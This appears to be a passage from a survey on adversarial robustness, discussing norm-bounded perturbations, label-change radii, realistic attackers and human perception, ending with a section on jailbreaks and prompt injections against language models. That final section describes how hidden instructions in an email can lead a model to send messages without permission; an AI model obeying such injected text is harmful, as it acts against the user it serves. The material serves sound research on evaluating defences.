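| Signal change below the label-change radius | Faint static over a whole photograph. Useful for comparing defences and for finding weight on directions that people ignore. | A sticker on a stop sign that is still readable. Useful for testing systems that face tampering or bad conditions. |
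| Signal change at or above the label-change radius | A few strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. Useful for testing whether a classifier responds to a real change of class. | A picture of another sign pasted over a stop sign. Useful for testing the safeguards around a classifier. |

Robust error compares predictions with the original label, so it makes sense only in the top row. In the bottom row, a classifier that repeats its original answer is usually wrong.

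The usual budgets don't fit neatly into one cell. At 8/255, most attacked CIFAR-10 images keep their class, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of them. Most viewers could see changes of that size in larger photographs.

### The case for small norm balls

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm ball "highly limited" as a model of real attackers but defend it as a research tool, mainly because other researchers can test and disprove claims about it. If a defence claims to withstand $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack within that limit refutes the claim, but one that changes each value by up to 0.1 does not, because on a CIFAR-10 image it can have an $\ell_2$ length of 5.5. Results stay comparable as long as attackers keep to the stated budget.

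A precise worst case also helps find rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack that searches for the failure directly has a much better chance.

Small balls also let researchers label perturbed images without asking people. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) treats a norm as a way to extend an image's label to nearby points, and finds that some norms do this better than others. In his MNIST comparison, a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart in $\ell_2$, while a change of 0.3 at every pixel has an $\ell_2$ length of 8.4 and can still leave a digit easy to read. The same 7 and 9 were 0.996 apart in $\ell_\infty$, so a radius of 0.3 allows the noise without reaching the other digit. But a digit can change class without matching a natural example, and Tramèr and colleagues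 changed the class of about a fifth of digits within that radius. Only a smaller ball ensures that errors come from the classifier rather than from a label that no longer fits the image.

Carlini and colleagues add that a system which fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. This follows if the realistic attacker can make every change in the norm ball, but someone with a sticker cannot adjust each pixel separately. In the earlier linear example with weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the robust error was 21.2% against attacks in any direction and 11.5% against attacks along the signal. Robust error over a norm ball can therefore overstate the danger from an attacker with fewer options.

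In *Position*, a more recent defence, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish research on real security problems from research that aims to understand adversarial attacks. They argue that the second kind makes more progress on narrow, formal problems. Robustness to norm-bounded changes is still largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope of solving vaguer problems if researchers can't solve precise ones.

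### Real attackers and human perception

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change to the input, but found no convincing example. The five kinds of attacker they describe face very different limits on the signal and noise components of a perturbation.

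| What the attacker may submit | Example | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found | Both components must be invisible |
| A given input with its content preserved | A pirated boxing match that has to pass a copyright filter | The signal must survive, but the orthogonal change can be large |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguised face that has to pass guards who don't know the person | No original input for comparison |
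| Anything that carries certain content | Spam or malware | The content must survive, but no original is necessary |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | None |

Splitting a perturbation into signal and noise makes sense only in the top two rows of the table, where the attacker starts from a given input. A spammer doesn't need one, because they can write a message from scratch. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match does start from a given input, but has no reason to hide the changes, because viewers will put up with cropping or a distracting border.

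Papers on defences often cite altered stop signs as a threat to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Practitioners may also have doubts about the threat. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but said the field "looks futuristic".

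Norms also match human perception poorly. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows two CIFAR-10 images that still look much like the originals after being slightly rotated and shifted. But their $\ell_2$ distances from the originals are at least 15.83, more than 30 times the customary budget of 0.5. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks are still vulnerable to such rotations and shifts, and argues that no single, simple type of perturbation is likely to be enough.

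Small distances can be just as misleading. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three studies, one for each of the $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Separate groups labelled unaltered images, images altered to fool a network, and images altered by a similarly small amount to fool people as well. When the researchers changed about 4% of a digit's pixels (roughly 31 of 784) to mislead people, participants gave the original label only 3% of the time. The budget therefore permits changes that make an image look like a different digit, though this doesn't mean that ordinary attacks do so.

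Enlarging the norm ball would not solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include some changes that leave a digit readable would also include digits of other classes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues with two such changes. Altering background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%, and drawing a line at a random angle across the digit caused an error after a median of six tries. Separate budgets avoid this conflict, because the orthogonal budget can be large while the signal budget stays below the label-change radius.

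### Replies to the critics

Defences often raise the ordinary error, which helps an attacker who submits natural inputs until one fails. Gilmer and colleagues therefore assume that a defence with a higher ordinary error makes a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate passage. He thinks how easily attackers can find and repeat an error matters more than how much of the input space produces errors. He suggests choosing a classifier according to how often attackers are likely to be present.

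If a defence lowers clean accuracy by $C$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $G$ points, it improves overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+G}.$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8% and raised accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 from 0% to 70.9%. The break-even share is therefore about 6%. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers keep to the budget. If they can draw a line across the image instead, $G$ may be close to zero.

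A more direct way to deal with invalid images is to redesign attacks so that they produce only images that still match their labels, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose. Until such attacks exist, researchers could remove invalid images from the test, but they would have to check every attacked image, not just those that the network gets wrong. If an attack turns a horse into a deer and the network still answers "horse", the test wrongly counts that answer as correct.

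Norm balls are still not a good model of most attackers. In another note in the paper, Goodfellow defends studying small perturbations as basic research that may later help security. Gilmer and colleagues also accept reasons other than security for studying them, as long as researchers state those reasons.

### Stickers, masks and blur

Visible changes that preserve the class are closer to what many systems will encounter. Clarysse and colleagues give the examples of stickers on traffic signs, masks over parts of faces, and motion blur in photographs of animals. Such changes may also reduce the signal, which is why training against them can have the harmful effects described earlier.

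Norm budgets often exclude masks and motion blur. The 2×2 black squares that Clarysse and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 cover only 0.4% of the image, but blacking out four white pixels changes the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 3.5, seven times the usual budget. A budget for masks would more naturally limit their area, and one for blur would limit the distance the object moves during the exposure.

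Showing that an attack never changes the true class is difficult. In the linear model of Clarysse and colleagues, the class cannot change if the signal changes by less than $r/2$. For photographs, limiting a mask's area guarantees very little, because the same small square might cover a patch of sky or the only visible part of a distant bird.

Human checks cover only the examples that people see. If people keep the original label on all 300 randomly chosen masked images, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of random masks change the label. But an attacker chooses the mask deliberately and may find one of the exceptions. Some of the best automatic measures of whether two images have the same content rely on neural networks, as Gilmer and colleagues note, and an attack might fool those networks too.

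Gilmer and colleagues suggest agreeing on several families of transformations that preserve content, then holding some out of training for testing. Such a test can show whether robustness extends to unfamiliar changes, but it doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee, and people still have to decide how strong each transformation may be. Researchers could also limit changes to regions that clearly don't matter, such as the area around a digit, but the test would then exclude stickers and masks on the object.

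### Would people notice a large change to the signal?

Some theorists limit the signal component much more tightly than the orthogonal one, on the grounds that people would notice a larger change. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, define "strong-adversarial" examples, which have to cause an error while satisfying

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\langle\delta,u\rangle|\le\varepsilon_s .$$

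Limiting how much the attacker can change the signal makes robustness much easier to achieve. Shi and Ding argue that a perturbation is hard to see if it is shorter than the noise, whose length grows with $\sqrt d$. If the attacker may use that whole budget to change the signal, a robust linear classifier can exist only if the signal also grows with $\sqrt d$. With this separate limit, a signal a few times longer than $\sigma$ is enough in any number of dimensions, provided the classifier gives almost no weight to the noise.

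They illustrate this with a grid of 361 cells, where the class depends on whether the centre cell is bright or dark. The signal has length 4, the noise has $\sigma=1$, and the total budget is 5.7. The table applies their formula to a classifier whose weights point exactly along the signal.

| Limit on the signal change | Robust error |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3.5 | 31% |
| No separate limit | 96% |

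A typical image loses its signal at a change of size 4, so larger changes aren't fair tests of robustness. But this doesn't justify the limit of 1.2 that Shi and Ding use in their illustration. A change of 2 or even 3.5 leaves the centre of a typical image on the correct side, so a classifier should still give the original answer. To exclude those changes, one must also show that people would notice them.

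Even in this example, the claim is doubtful. On the grey scale Shi and Ding use to display the grid, lowering the centre cell from 4 to 2 changes its brightness from 99.5% to 93.5% of white. Few viewers would notice that in a noisy image. A limit based on visibility should therefore be at least 2, and at 2 the robust error is about nine times as high as at 1.2.

Visibility also depends on where the signal lies. Suppose the same signal is spread over all 361 cells in an irregular pattern of slightly brighter and darker values. The classification problem is mathematically equivalent, so the error rates in the table stay the same. But reversing the class completely changes each cell by only 0.42, less than half the standard deviation of its noise. A viewer would probably see no difference, although the change is twice the label-change radius.

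The argument from visibility works best when someone checks the input before it can cause harm, recognises the change and can act. Sharif and colleagues give the example of airport security staff, who can stop a person in disguise if they see through the disguise. A guard is in a similar position when comparing a visitor's face with the photograph that a recognition system has matched to it.

Often, nobody sees the input in time to stop an attack, or the people who see it don't want to stop it. A spam filter or malware detector acts before a person sees the input, and a passenger might notice a strange sign only after the car has driven past it. The viewers of a pirated match want the attack to succeed. In such cases, a visible change to the signal can be a serious attack as long as it stays below the label-change radius.

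People also can't be expected to notice changes to a signal they don't use. For example, an attack on the AI-generated image detectors described earlier can reverse their classifications while the picture looks much the same.

Finally, the altered image may look natural. Shi and Ding changed a handwritten 1 into another digit by hand, using a perturbation of about 2.3 in $\ell_2$. An attack of almost the same length made a network misread the 1 but left it recognisable. Someone who sees only the hand-altered image has little reason to suspect tampering. If the digit is part of the amount on a cheque, the forgery may succeed because the bank's software reads the new digit correctly.

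That forgery should be left out of robust error because the digit has changed, whether or not anyone would notice. The label-change radius is therefore a better general limit on the signal component than visibility. Justifying a tighter limit requires a specific scenario with an observer who can intervene.

### Text and language models

The split between signal and noise applies only loosely to text, partly because the number of altered words is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and preserve it. Restricting changes to synonyms is safer, but *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) notes that even such restrictions don't guarantee the same meaning.

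Henderson and colleagues give the example of a film review that ranks a performance among the actor's best screen work. An attack adds the words "cram cheesy", and the classifier's answer changes from positive to negative. They consider the new answer less likely to be a mistake, because the added words may have changed the sentiment.

Instead of requiring the output to stay the same, they divide the change in the output by the change in the input:

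$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{out}}\big(f(x),\,f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{D_{\mathrm{in}}(x,\,x_{\mathrm{adv}})} .$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ are chosen distance measures, such as the difference between numerical representations of two sentences. An unusually high ratio suggests an error. In a test on text summaries, the average ratio was about 135 for attacked sentences and 2.2 for pairs of ordinary sentences.

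The result depends heavily on the distance measure. One attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a news sentence about a government. A reader would see that this changed the description of the government, but the measured input distance was 0.00 to two decimal places, and the ratio was 4,694. A high ratio can therefore come from a poor distance measure as well as from a fragile model.

A sentiment classifier has classes, and people can judge whether an edited review is still positive, but general-purpose language models often have no classes. Rando and colleagues discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. An attack on an image classifier has to preserve the class, because if the attacker turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A jailbreak has no such requirement, because the harmful output is unacceptable whatever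 the prompt. Without an original class, there is no label-change radius, and researchers usually let the attacker write any prompt.

Having to avoid only harmful outputs doesn't necessarily make the model's problem simpler. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Some apparently successful attacks are also trivial, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt.

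Researchers have found directions in language models' internal representations that help predict unwanted behaviour. One could project a change in those representations onto such a direction, much as one projects an image perturbation onto $u$. This would describe what the model responds to, which may differ from what makes a request harmful to a person. Rando and colleagues also cite evidence that defences based on such directions do not reliably prevent the behaviour.

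Prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, are somewhat closer to the image setting. If the user asks for a summary of an email, instructions hidden in the email don't change what the user wants, so the attack resembles a consistent perturbation. Success can also be clear, for instance when the model sends a message without permission. However, the attacker may add almost any text, and there is no agreed way to measure an injection's size.

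Researchers could still set artificial limits. Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks restricted to a fixed-length prefix or a bounded number of edits to a sentence. A limit of 20 added words, for example, would make attacks and defences easier to compare, but it would not separate words that change the meaning of a request from words that only affect the model.
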